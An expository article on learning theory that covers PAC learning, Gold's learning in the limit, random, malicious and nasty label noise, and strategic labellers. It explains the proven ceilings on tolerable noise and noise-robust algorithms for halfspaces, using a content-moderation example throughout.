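# Adversarial and strategic rejections: malicious noise, nasty noise and strategyproof preference learning

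## Learning from approvals and rejections, and how labels go wrong

Supervised machine learning infers a general rule from labelled examples. In the simplest case, each label is either an approval (a "positive example" in textbooks), which marks an item as fitting the rule or as acceptable, or a rejection (a "negative example"), which marks it as outside the rule. Since the 1960s learning theorists have asked how much a learner gains from seeing rejections as well as approvals, and since the 1980s how much of that gain survives when some of the labels are wrong. The second question now matters in practice because developers train AI systems on the judgements of large numbers of people, some of whom are careless and some of whom have a reason to mislead.

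A moderator on a discussion site marks posts as acceptable or not, and a program has to learn to do the same. The moderator is the labeller, and the rule the moderator follows is the target. The program has no access to the target, only to a sample of, say, a few hundred posts with their verdicts. From this sample it outputs a rule of its own, the hypothesis. The hypothesis isn't expected to match the target on every post, so the site sets two limits. The allowed error ε is the largest share of future posts that the hypothesis may misjudge. The confidence parameter δ is the largest acceptable chance that an unrepresentative sample produces a hypothesis with error above ε. If ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, there must be at least a 99 per cent chance that the hypothesis judges at least 95 per cent of future posts correctly.

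### The PAC model

A class of candidate rules is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some learner can meet any such ε and δ with a number of examples fixed in advance, whichever rule in the class is the target and whatever mix of posts the site receives. The model is usually credited to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant. In *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out that Valiant's own learner was different, because it received only approvals, could request the label of any item it chose, and had to avoid every wrongful acceptance.

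In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li split the examples between two sources. One returns approvals, drawn at random from the acceptable items, and the other returns rejections, drawn at random from the unacceptable ones. The hypothesis then has two errors, the share of acceptable items it rejects and the share of unacceptable items it accepts, and both must stay below ε. On a site where 99 posts in 100 are acceptable, a program that accepts everything has an overall error of only 1 per cent, but its error on the unacceptable posts is 100 per cent. The split also allows for learners that use only one source. A positive-only learner draws only approvals but must still be accurate on both kinds of item.

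*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) calculates how many examples a learner needs from a single stream of correctly labelled ones. Suppose the class holds N rules and the learner outputs any rule that agrees with all m examples. A rule with error above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than N of these bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is below N·e^(−εm). This bound falls to δ when m reaches (1/ε) ln(N/δ). For the site above, 369 posts are enough for a million candidate rules, and 507 are enough for a billion.

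Infinite classes need another measure of size, such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of items that a class's rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "accept every post shorter than t words" have VC dimension 1, because they can accept or reject any single post, but no such rule accepts the longer of two posts and rejects the shorter. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) recall in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* that, with both approvals and rejections, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The learner can then choose any rule from the class that fits a large enough sample.

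### Whether the target can be found at all

Honest rejections can help a learner in three ways. They can let it find a target it otherwise couldn't, reduce the data and computing it needs, and increase the amount of label error it can tolerate. The starkest result concerns the first benefit and predates PAC learning. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied learning in the limit, in which a learner receives an endless stream of examples and revises its guess after each one. It succeeds if its guess is correct from some finite time onward, even if it can't tell when that has happened. Gold compared two kinds of stream. One contains only approvals, in any order and with any repetitions, and eventually includes every member of the target. The other lists every item, inside or outside the target, with its correct label.

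Suppose the items are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the target is either a finite set of numbers or the set of all numbers. Suppose also that a learner can find every finite set from approvals alone. If it receives 1 repeatedly, it must eventually guess {1}, because this is a legitimate stream for that set. If it then receives 2 repeatedly, it must eventually guess {1, 2}, because everything so far is a legitimate beginning for that set. Continuing in this way with 3, 4 and so on produces a stream that contains every number and is therefore legitimate for the set of all numbers, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often on it. A learner that finds every finite set therefore fails on the infinite one.

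A full list of approvals and rejections removes the difficulty. The learner guesses "all numbers" until the first rejection arrives, then guesses the set of numbers approved so far. If the target is finite, a rejection must eventually arrive, and after that the guess is permanently correct once every member has appeared. Gold stated, in an abstract reproduced by the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, that a full labelled list suffices for the large class of context-sensitive languages, while approvals alone do not suffice even for the much simpler regular languages. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, extend both results to detecting false statements made by language models.

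Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out the same construction for any endless chain of ever larger targets together with their union, and corrects several misreadings of the theorem. The theorem is about classes of targets, since any single target can be learned by a learner that always guesses it. A better memory or a clever bias doesn't help, because the argument covers every function from examples to guesses. The learner fails because the candidate targets nest inside one another. Once it has settled on a target that is too large, no further approval can contradict it, a failure that Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, calls over-generalisation. In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that approvals suffice exactly when every target in the class has a finite "telltale" set of members that no smaller target in the class fully contains, and a program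 can list those telltales. If the class consists of the set of all numbers and every finite set of numbers, the set of all numbers has no telltale, because any finite collection of numbers is itself one of the smaller targets.

None of this makes rejections more useful than approvals. Shinohara (1985), in *Inductive Inference from Negative Data*, proved that the class of finite sets can be learned from approvals alone but not from rejections alone. After any finite number of rejections, some number has not yet appeared, and the learner cannot tell whether it belongs to the target or will be rejected later. Gold's impossibility result for approvals also depends on two demanding assumptions. The first is that the examples may arrive in the worst possible order. If the approvals are instead samples of the language itself, Hsu, Chater and Vitányi outline a proof that a learner can recover the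 process that generates it, for a wide class of languages. The second is that the learner must identify the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) showed that if the learner only has to produce new acceptable items, approvals are enough for every countable family of targets. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) discusses this result alongside Gold's.

### Data and computing

Gold's model sets no advance limit on the number of examples, and some targets may need more than others. PAC learning fixes the number in advance, and approvals alone are then not enough to learn even some simple classes. One such class, with VC dimension 1, consists of the rule that accepts everything and the rules that accept everything except one item. Suppose the target excludes a single post x, and x is the only unacceptable post that ever comes up, while the acceptable posts are so varied that most remain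 unseen after any fixed number of approvals. The learner can't tell x from the other unseen posts. It has to accept nearly all of them to be accurate on the acceptable ones, so it will very probably accept x too. Hanneke and colleagues prove that over an infinite domain, even Valiant's original learner, which can ask about items of its choice, cannot learn this class. Labelled examples of both kinds make the problem easy. The first rejection identifies x, and if 93 random posts include no rejection, the learner can be 99 per cent sure that x makes up less than 5 per cent of posts and can accept everything.

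Half-planes are a more familiar case, in which each rule draws a straight line across a plane and accepts the points on one side. Natarajan showed in 1987 that approvals alone cannot teach them, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes. A learner that sees only approvals can safely accept only the items that every rule consistent with those approvals accepts, so its natural hypothesis is the intersection of those rules. The matching condition from Ben-David and colleagues is that approvals suffice exactly when the finite intersections of rules in the class have finite VC dimension. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, but their intersections include polygons with any number of sides. These polygons can pick out any subset of any finite set of points on a circle, so the intersections have infinite VC dimension and no number of approvals is enough.

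An intersection of rules usually lies outside the class, which is a further problem if the learner has to output a rule from the class. This requirement does not change which classes are learnable from both kinds of label, but with approvals alone it makes some classes unlearnable and others learnable only by a learner that makes random choices. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, found a class of VC dimension two for which the standard axioms of mathematics do not settle whether a learner without random choices exists. The larger rules in that class all accept a common pool of items plus one extra item each. Approvals from the pool never reveal which extra item is right, so the learner has to guess. Random choices spread the risk of a wrong guess, while a deterministic learner must make its guess vary with the sample,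 and whether it can do so depends on how large an infinite set the pool is. On any countable domain the axioms do settle whether a deterministic learner exists, but the learner still has to guess.

In computing time, however, approvals can have the advantage over rejections. Suppose the target is a list of conditions that a post must all meet, such as "no slur" and "no link". A learner can start with every possible condition and strike out each one that an approved post violates. This method uses only approvals, and it is the simplest case of an algorithm by Valiant that runs in polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem). Kearns and Li report that no polynomial-time learner can learn such rules from rejections alone. A rejected post violates at least one condition, but the learner isn't told which. However, if even one post containing a slur is wrongly approved,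 the striking-out method permanently deletes the condition "no slur".

### Random errors in the labels

The mildest kind of error is random classification noise, which Angluin and Laird introduced. Items are drawn at random as usual, and the labeller reports each correct label with probability 1 − η and the opposite label with probability η, independently each time. The noise rate η has to be below one half, since at one half the labels carry no information. A tired moderator who occasionally makes mistakes, equally often on every kind of post, fits this description.

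With noisy labels perhaps no rule fits the whole sample, so Angluin and Laird's learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. A rule with true error d disagrees with a noisy example in two cases: it is wrong about the item and the label is correct, or it is right and the label is flipped. Together these have probability d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η, which equals η + d(1 − 2η). The target itself has d = 0 and disagrees at rate η. Every rule with error above ε disagrees at a rate at least ε(1 − 2η) higher, so a large enough sample tells them apart. Enough, for N rules, is

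m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

For the site with a million candidate rules and a moderator who errs 30 per cent of the time, the learner has to distinguish a rule that disagrees with 30 per cent of the labels from one that disagrees with 32 per cent. It therefore needs about 95,600 posts instead of 369, but the guarantee is as strong as before.

Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an impractical amount of computing. Angluin and Laird gave a fast method for lists of conditions like those above, and *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) explained why such methods are common. A learner that uses its examples only to estimate probabilities over the whole stream can correct those estimates for the noise. Kearns showed that practically every class of rules then known to be efficiently learnable has a learner of this kind, which tolerates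 random noise at rates approaching one half. The notable exception was parity rules, which depend on whether the number of features present from a fixed list is odd or even.

These results depend on seeing both approvals and rejections. For a learner that sees only approvals, Kearns and Li prove that the tolerable rate of the same random noise is below ε/(1 + ε) for nearly every class of interest, or about 9 per cent at ε = 0.1. Their proof uses two rules and three posts, u, v and w. Rule 1 approves u and v and rejects w; rule 2 approves v and w and rejects u. Suppose that under rule 1 a true approval is u with probability ε and v otherwise, and every true rejection is w. With probability η, noise replaces a true approval with w. Under rule 2, u and w trade places throughout. At η = ε/(1 + ε) the two streams of approvals are identical, so a learner that sees only approvals cannot tell which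 rule it faces, however much data it has. A learner that also saw rejections could quickly tell the rules apart, since even with noise the rejections are mostly w under rule 1 and mostly u under rule 2. The argument assumes that the learner knows only an upper limit on the noise rate.

### What a labeller may do

Labellers worse than the tired moderator have more control over how examples are corrupted, or over which ones are. Under malicious noise, each example is selected independently with probability η, and an adversary replaces the whole of each selected example with whatever it likes. Valiant proposed this model in 1985, and Kearns and Li gave the adversary unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the target and of the learner's internal state. The adversary can submit posts that no user would ever write, and the noise rate a learner can tolerate falls from nearly one half to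 roughly ε.

Under nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz later defined, the adversary sees the whole clean sample and then chooses which share η of it to corrupt. Suppose that 12 posts in a sample of 1,000 show how the moderator treats medical advice, and that η is 0.02. The nasty adversary may corrupt 20 posts, so it can rewrite all 12. Under malicious noise at the same rate, chance determines which posts the adversary can corrupt, and on average these would include only about 0.24 of the 12.

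Each of these labellers can do roughly anything the previous one can at the same η. A labeller who tells the truth selectively fits less neatly into this order. This labeller gives only correct rejections but chooses which ones the learner sees, as when a site publishes its removals of obvious spam but not the borderline ones. A noise rate doesn't measure this selection, because no label is false. In Gold's example, the learner needs only one rejection to give up the guess "all numbers", but a labeller who withholds every rejection leaves the learner with only approvals.

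A strategic labeller misreports when doing so brings the learned result closer to what they want. For example, a moderator who also sells things on the site might mark competitors' advertisements as unacceptable but label everything else honestly. Because such a labeller misreports only to get a result they prefer, the designer can look for a strategyproof rule, under which no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The designer doesn't have this option against a hostile adversary, whose aim is to ruin the hypothesis.

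Much of the human judgement that goes into AI systems consists of preference comparisons. A labeller sees two outputs, A and B, and picks the better one, approving it and rejecting the other relative to it. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score r and sets the probability that a labeller prefers A to B at e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73 per cent and a lead of two points 88 per cent. A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that developers fit so that its scores make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) they then train a system to produce outputs that score highly, and Karbasi and colleagues think their theorem helps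 explain why this kind of feedback has proved so useful. The formula allows for honest error, but of a different kind from Angluin and Laird's, because labellers go against the higher score often when two outputs have close scores and seldom when the scores are far apart. It also depends only on differences between scores, so comparisons alone cannot show which outputs are acceptable. A labeller who reverses one comparison falsifies both an approval and a rejection.

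## Malicious noise: an adversary controls a random share of the examples

Suppose a hostile group controls 2 per cent of the accounts that send labelled posts to the discussion site, and the site picks an account at random each time its program needs an example. An honest account sends a typical post with the correct verdict, and a hostile account sends whatever post and verdict will do the most damage. This is malicious noise at a rate of η = 0.02. Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, suspected that learning under such noise "is only feasible with very low error rates". Kearns and Li quote this remark and prove a formal version of it.

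### What the adversary knows and controls

Kearns and Li define the noise separately for each of their two sources. When the learner requests an approval, it receives a random acceptable post with probability 1 − η. With probability η, the adversary picks any post, and the learner receives it as an approval. Requests for rejections work the same way. If there is a single stream of labelled examples, the adversary picks the verdict as well as the post. The adversary can also send correctly labelled posts that are rare on the site, to distort the learner's estimate of which posts are common.

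The adversary knows the target, the learner's internal state, the distributions of posts and everything that has happened so far, so it can choose each malicious example based on all the earlier ones. It doesn't know the learner's future random choices or the honest examples still to come, though Kearns and Li note that their results hold even if it does.

The adversary cannot choose which draws it controls. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses this limitation to separate noise from data poisoning, in which an attacker chooses which examples to change, up to a fixed number. In a sample of 1,000 posts, the hostile accounts supply 20 on average. The other 980 or so are still a fair random sample of the site, and the group can't remove or alter them.

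The hypothesis's error is still measured only on honest posts, so the learner doesn't have to predict what the hostile accounts will send. Kearns and Li made the model pessimistic because PAC learning assumes nothing about which posts the site receives, and they wanted to assume equally little about the errors. In real systems, errors may be rare but follow no simple pattern, for example when faulty equipment garbles a burst of data.

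### The ceiling on the noise rate

Kearns and Li prove in their Theorem 1 that no learner can tolerate a malicious noise rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more, where ε is the allowed error. The limit is about 9.1 per cent for an allowed error of 10 per cent and about 0.99 per cent for an allowed error of 1 per cent. More examples or computing time do not raise it.

The proof uses the method of induced distributions, which finds two targets, and an adversary for each, such that the noisy examples have exactly the same distribution whichever target is true. The learner then has no evidence for choosing between them. Kearns and Li used the same method with three posts, u, v and w, in their argument about randomly mislabelled approvals, described in the previous section. That argument does not hold for a learner that also sees rejections, so the proof for malicious noise adds a fourth post, x, and has the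 adversary disguise the rejections too.

Both rules approve v and reject x. Rule 1 approves u and rejects w, while rule 2 approves w and rejects u. If rule 1 is the target, a true approval is u with probability ε and v otherwise, and a true rejection is w with probability ε and x otherwise. If rule 2 is the target, the same probabilities hold with u and w swapped. A hypothesis that misclassifies any of the four posts has an error of at least ε on the acceptable or the unacceptable posts, so the learner has to classify all four correctly.

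If rule 1 is the target, the adversary sends w whenever it controls an approval and u whenever it controls a rejection. If rule 2 is the target, it sends u as an approval and w as a rejection. The learner then receives approvals with these probabilities:

| Post received as an approval | Rule 1 is the target | Rule 2 is the target | Both, at ε = 0.1 and η = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | (1 − η)ε | η | 1/11 |
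| v | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | 9/11 |
| w | η | (1 − η)ε | 1/11 |

The columns for the two rules agree when η = (1 − η)ε, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε). At ε = 0.1 this is 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. True approvals of u make up 10/11 × 1/10 = 1/11 of the stream if rule 1 is the target, and false approvals of u make up the same share if rule 2 is the target. Either way, the learner receives approvals of u, v and w in the proportions 1 : 9 : 1, and rejections of u, x and w in the same proportions.

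A learner that outputs rule 1 with 99 per cent probability when rule 1 is the target will therefore wrongly output it with the same probability when rule 2 is the target. If the adversary controls more than 1/11 of the draws, it sends honest examples on the extra draws. At η = 0.2, for instance, it needs to corrupt only 5/11 of the draws it controls.

Nearly every class of interest contains two rules that differ in this way. The theorem also shows that the best possible error at noise rate η is about η/(1 − η), or 2.04 per cent for the site with 2 per cent hostile accounts. This limit applies to hypotheses that give each post one fixed verdict. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that random predictions can halve it.

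### Why random flips do not create this ceiling

Under random classification noise, a learner can reach any allowed error at any noise rate below one half. Diochnos gives a version of the proof with a single stream and two items, which clearly shows the difference between the two kinds of noise. Suppose one standard post makes up 90 per cent of the site's traffic and one piece of medical advice the other 10 per cent. Two candidate rules agree on the standard post but disagree on the medical advice, and η is 1/11.

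Under random noise, the medical advice gets a wrong label only if the site draws it and the labeller then makes a mistake. Wrongly labelled medical advice therefore makes up 1/10 × 1/11 of the sample, or about 0.9 per cent, while correctly labelled medical advice makes up 9.1 per cent, so correct labels outnumber wrong ones by ten to one. The malicious adversary uses every example it controls to give the medical advice a wrong label. Wrongly labelled medical advice then also makes up 9.1 per cent of the sample, so correct and wrong labels are equally common.

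Under random flips, the most accurate rule always has the fewest disagreements on average, as the formula in the previous section implies. A malicious adversary can give a less accurate rule fewer disagreements. At η = 0.15 in the same example, the true rule disagrees with 15 per cent of the examples and the false one with 8.5 per cent.

The ceiling comes from the adversary's power to choose the post, which lets it concentrate a small share of the sample on a rare kind of item. Diochnos also analyses an adversary that can choose whether to flip each label it controls but can't change the post. Against that adversary, minimising disagreements needs no more examples than it does under random flips, provided that the target is among the candidate rules.

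### Learning by minimising disagreements

When the noise rate η is well below the ceiling, a learner can succeed by choosing a rule that fits most of the sample. Kearns and Li's Theorem 7 shows this for any finite class when η is below ε/4. The learner draws a large sample from each source and outputs any rule that disagrees with at most a share ε/2 of the examples in each sample.

The target very probably passes this test, because only malicious examples can disagree with it, and on average they make up less than ε/4 of the sample. A rule that wrongly rejects a share ε or more of the acceptable posts disagrees, on average, with at least a share (1 − η)ε of the noisy approvals, even if every malicious example agrees with it. This share is more than 3ε/4 because η is below one quarter. The cut-off of ε/2 lies midway between ε/4 and 3ε/4, so a large enough sample separates the target from every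 bad rule. The same reasoning applies to rules that wrongly accept unacceptable posts.

For N rules, (24/ε)(ln N + ln(2/δ)) examples from each source are enough. With a million rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 9,200 approvals and as many rejections are enough for the learner to tolerate any malicious noise rate below 1.25 per cent. The ceiling at this ε is 4.8 per cent. The rate in the theorem is below the ceiling by only a constant factor, so the tolerable rate for finite classes is proportional to ε.

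Finding a rule with so few disagreements may take far too long. The obvious method is to try every rule, but if the target is a list of conditions chosen from n possible ones, there are 2^n candidate lists, about a million for n = 20 and more than 10^18 for n = 60. Kearns and Li also give evidence that a much faster method will be hard to find. They connect the problem to set cover, where the task is to choose sets from a given family that together cover a collection of items at the lowest total weight. Each condition "covers" the rejected posts that violate it, and the learner needs conditions that together cover nearly all the rejections. A fast learner that outputs such lists and tolerates close to the optimal noise rate would yield a better approximation for set cover than the standard greedy method.

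### Rerunning an ordinary learner

Theorem 12 gives a fast alternative, which runs any fast learner designed for clean examples many times, each time on fresh examples. Let s be the number of examples this learner needs to reach an error of ε/8 with probability one half. The probability that a run contains no malicious examples is (1 − η)^s. If η is at most (ln s)/s, this is at least roughly 1/s, and Kearns and Li use the lower bound 1/s². A run therefore has no malicious examples and reaches the target error with probability at least 1/(2s²), so more than 2s² ln(3/δ) runs will very probably include at least one that does both.

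The learner can't tell which run was the good one, so it tests all the resulting hypotheses on another noisy sample and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements. As in Theorem 7, bad hypotheses disagree noticeably more often than good ones, as long as η is also at most ε/8.

For a million rules and ε = 0.05, the noise-free formula of the previous section gives s ≈ 2,300. The conversion tolerates a noise rate of (ln s)/s, or about 0.33 per cent, roughly a quarter of what Theorem 7 allows. At that rate, only about one run in 2,350 is clean. With δ = 0.01, the learner needs around 27,000 runs, and over 60 million examples, to make the risk of having no good run as small as the proof requires.

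These requirements are large but polynomial in s, so any class with a fast learner for clean examples also has a fast learner that tolerates some malicious noise. But the tolerated rate falls as the VC dimension d of the class grows. Even the best learners need a sample of order d/ε, so the conversion tolerates a rate of at most order (ε/d) ln(d/ε), whereas the ceiling doesn't depend on d. For lists of n conditions, the rate is of order (ε/n) ln(n/ε), which for large n is still more than any learner restricted to one kind of example can tolerate.

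### The number of examples needed near the ceiling

Even with unlimited computing time, learning takes more examples as the noise rate η approaches the ceiling of ε/(1 + ε). In 1999 Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues proved in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* that learning a class of VC dimension d takes at least ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors, where Δ = ε/(1 + ε) − η is the distance from the noise rate to the ceiling.

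The example with u, v, w and x shows why a term like ε/Δ² appears. Just below the ceiling, u and w each make up nearly a fraction ε of the approvals, and their shares differ by about Δ. After m approvals, their counts differ by about mΔ, while chance fluctuations are about √(mε). The difference exceeds the fluctuations only when m is larger than about ε/Δ². With ε = 0.1 and d = 50, raising the noise rate from 8 to 9 per cent increases the whole bound from about 5,400 examples to about 176,000, with constants and logarithms left out.

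According to the conference version, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner that minimises disagreements needs at least about dε/Δ² examples when the noise rate is near the ceiling. By the same rough count, that is 6 million examples at a noise rate of 9 per cent. For the class of all subsets of d items, however, the researchers found another algorithm that needs only about as many examples as the general lower bound.

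### Halfspaces

A halfspace generalizes the half-plane of the previous section to any number of dimensions. If a program describes each post by d numbers, such as its length and link count, a halfspace approves the posts for which a weighted sum of these numbers exceeds a threshold. Without noise, linear programming finds a suitable halfspace quickly. With malicious noise, the tolerable noise rate depends heavily on what the designer can assume about the honest posts.

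Researchers have relied on two kinds of assumption. One is that the posts follow a log-concave distribution, which has a single peak and tails that fall off at least exponentially, as a Gaussian does. The other is a margin γ, meaning that no honest post lies closer than γ to the target's boundary. Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, gives the history of fast algorithms, with constant factors left out:

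| Year | Assumption about honest posts | Malicious noise rate tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | none | ε/d |
| 2009 | spread evenly over a sphere | ε²/log(d/ε) |
| 2009 | log-concave, with equal spread in every direction | ε³/log²(d/ε) |
| 2011 | margin γ | εγ√log(1/γ) |
| 2017 | log-concave, with equal spread in every direction | ε |
| 2020 | margin γ and a mixture of log-concave clusters | γ |
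| 2024 | margin γ and a mixture of log-concave clusters | a fixed constant |

The 2009 result was an advance because the tolerable noise rate depended on the number of dimensions only through a logarithm. At ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000, the formula for the sphere gives a rate of 0.09 per cent, compared with 0.001 per cent for ε/d. The drawback was a higher power of ε. The 2011 result, by Long and Servedio, needed no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but at small margins it was no better than the 1988 result. Long and Servedio also showed that a common family of methods, which minimize a convex penalty instead of the number of mistakes, can tolerate a noise rate of at most order εγ when a margin is the only assumption.

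Shen's constant rate is consistent with Theorem 1, even though it doesn't shrink with ε, because the theorem's proof needs a distribution in which two rules differ on only a share ε of the posts. Shen assumes that the honest posts form at most 64 equally large clusters, and the margin keeps each cluster on one side of the boundary. Two rules that differ on any honest post therefore differ on a whole cluster, or at least 1/64 of the honest posts. To forge as many contrary examples, the adversary would have to control at least 1/65 of all examples. Li (2026) proves a general form of this condition in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*. With a margin, the adversary can make two rules indistinguishable only if there are at least (1 − η)/η clusters.

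Shen's algorithm minimises the hinge loss, a penalty that grows steadily as a post moves towards the boundary and then further onto the wrong side. A malicious post placed far out can therefore pull hard on the boundary. To limit this, the algorithm first weights the examples so that their weighted variance is small in every direction, then minimises the weighted penalty. If the hypothesis misclassifies an honest post, the many honest posts near it pull the boundary back, and the weights prevent the malicious posts from pulling harder.

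Shen proves that a noise rate of 1/2^32, or about one example in 4.3 billion, is tolerable. This exceeds the general ceiling only if ε is smaller than about the same number, which is far below any practical value. The result matters because it removes the dependence on ε. In *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025), Zeng and Shen obtained a constant rate for halfspaces in which only a few of the d features count. The number of examples their algorithm needs grows with the number of relevant features and only with a power of log d.

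The constant is tiny partly because the weighting step uses only variances. Li constructs an adversary that exploits this by hiding a share η of malicious points among genuine ones at a distance of σ/√η from the centre, where σ is the standard deviation of the honest data. These points add only σ² to the variance, so they don't stand out, but their combined pull is proportional to √η instead of η. One malicious example in 10,000 then pulls as hard as one in 100 would at an ordinary distance. Checking higher moments of the data weakens the attack, but the computing time required grows rapidly. Even then, the noise rate that Li's algorithm tolerates stays well below one half. Li's barriers apply to methods that use such moments to identify outliers, and other algorithms may avoid them.

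Adhikari and Zeng (2026), in *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers*, raise the constant considerably with a different first step. Their algorithm clusters the examples and discards those that disagree with their cluster's majority label, then minimises the hinge loss. With two labels, it tolerates a noise rate of 1/2^14, or about one example in 16,000, even against the stronger nasty adversary. This result and Shen's both need very well separated data. At ε = 0.1, the margin must be more than 20 times the largest standard deviation that the theorems allow within a cluster.

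No margin is necessary if the honest data are Gaussian and the learner has a clean, unlabelled sample of them. For this case, *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose error exceeds η by at most a chosen amount α, again even under nasty noise, if it may make random predictions. With 5 per cent noise and α = 0.01, the error is at most 6 per cent, which no constant-rate result comes close to. However, the running time is roughly d^(1/α²), which is polynomial in d for any fixed α but has an exponent of order 10,000 at α = 0.01.

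## What rejections add when both kinds of example are partly corrupted

The ceiling of ε/(1 + ε) on malicious noise holds even for learners that see both approvals and rejections. In most rich classes, the ceiling is much lower for a learner that sees only one of the two, and Kearns and Li calculate by how much. The difference between the ceilings measures how much rejections help when some of them are false.

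### The ceiling for one kind of example

Suppose posts can have t different faults, and the moderator objects to exactly one of them. Post uᵢ has only fault i, for each i from 1 to t, and post v has no faults. If the moderator objects to fault j, the target rejects uⱼ and approves v and the other u's. A class of rules is positive t-splittable if it contains t rules that divide some t + 1 items in this way, and negative t-splittable if the same holds with approval and rejection exchanged. A class of VC dimension d is at least (d − 1)-splittable in both senses, because its rules can label some set of d items in every possible way, and one of these items can serve as v.

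Theorem 2 states that if a class is positive t-splittable, a learner that uses only approvals cannot tolerate a malicious noise rate of ε/(t − 1) or more. If the class is negative t-splittable, the same limit applies to a learner that uses only rejections.

The proof applies the method of induced distributions to t rules instead of two. Suppose the moderator objects to fault j. A true approval is v with probability 1 − ε, and each of the t − 1 acceptable u's with probability ε/(t − 1). Every true rejection is uⱼ. The adversary sends uⱼ whenever it controls an approval. An approval reaching the learner is therefore uⱼ with probability η, and each of the other u's with probability (1 − η)ε/(t − 1). These probabilities are equal when η = ε/(t − 1 + ε), which is slightly below ε/(t − 1). At this rate all the u's arrive equally often, whichever fault the moderator objects to, so the learner has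 no evidence about which one is false.

The learner still has to decide which u's to accept. If it accepts uⱼ, it accepts every unacceptable post that comes up. If it rejects all the u's, it rejects a share ε of the acceptable posts, which is just too many. It can instead accept v and one u picked at random. This hypothesis wrongly rejects a share less than ε and fails only if the chosen u is uⱼ, which has probability 1/t. Averaged over the t possible targets, no other strategy fails less often.

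Theorem 2 assumes that δ is at most 1/t because a site that accepted a larger risk of failure could rely on the guess. Kearns and Li leave open whether a different proof could remove this condition. For larger δ, a weaker limit still holds because the argument also works with fewer faults. At δ = 0.05, for instance, it works with 19 faults and gives a limit of ε/18.

### Counting approvals and rejections

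Suppose the site checks every post for n = 100 warning signs, and the moderator's verdict depends only on how many of them a post shows. The moderator may accept any set of counts, for example 0 to 3 and also 7. Such rules are called symmetric functions. Of the 101 possible counts, one can serve as v and the other 100 as the u's, so the class is 100-splittable in both senses. If ε = 0.1 and δ is below 1 per cent, a learner restricted to one kind of example cannot tolerate a noise rate of 0.1/99, or about 0.10 per cent.

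Kearns and Li's Theorem 10 gives an algorithm that uses only approvals. It accepts a count if posts with that count make up at least ε/(4n) of the approvals, which is 0.025 per cent here. The threshold has to be this low because many acceptable counts may each be rare. Even if all 101 counts fall just below it, the algorithm wrongly rejects only about 2.5 per cent of the approvals it has seen. But a low threshold is easy for an adversary to reach, since it can put all its false approvals on one unacceptable count. The algorithm is safe up to a noise rate of ε/(8n), at which the false approvals average half the threshold.

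The algorithm of Theorem 11 draws equally many approvals and rejections and accepts a count if it has at least as many approvals as rejections. If the target rejects a count, every approval of it is false and comes from the adversary, and the same is true of every rejection if the target accepts the count. For each count, the smaller group, whether approvals or rejections, is therefore no larger than the number of malicious examples with that count. The hypothesis disagrees only with these smaller groups, so in total it disagrees with no more examples than the adversary controls. If η is at most ε/8, it very probably disagrees with at most a fraction ε/2 of either sample, and by Theorem 7 such a hypothesis is accurate enough.

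With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.005, the two algorithms compare as follows:

| Examples used | Noise rate the algorithm tolerates | Ceiling for any learner | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals only | 0.0125% | 0.10% | about 255,000 approvals |
| Approvals and rejections | 1.25% | 9.1% | about 18,000 of each |

The learner with both kinds of example tolerates a hundred times as much noise as the approval-only learner, with a seventh of the data. Its sample size is within a constant factor of what any learner needs even without noise. Kearns and Li don't know whether learning from approvals alone requires the extra factor of n in the sample size.

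The gap between 1.25 and 9.1 per cent comes from the proof's generous margins for chance. Suppose the sample is so large that chance no longer matters, and the learner wrongly rejects counts that make up a share e of the acceptable posts. Honest approvals of these counts are a share (1 − η)e of all approvals, and the false rejections that outnumber them are at most a share η of all rejections. So e is at most η/(1 − η), which is below ε whenever η is below ε/(1 + ε). Given enough examples, simple counting therefore works at any noise rate below the general ceiling, which is about 90 times the ceiling for one kind of example.

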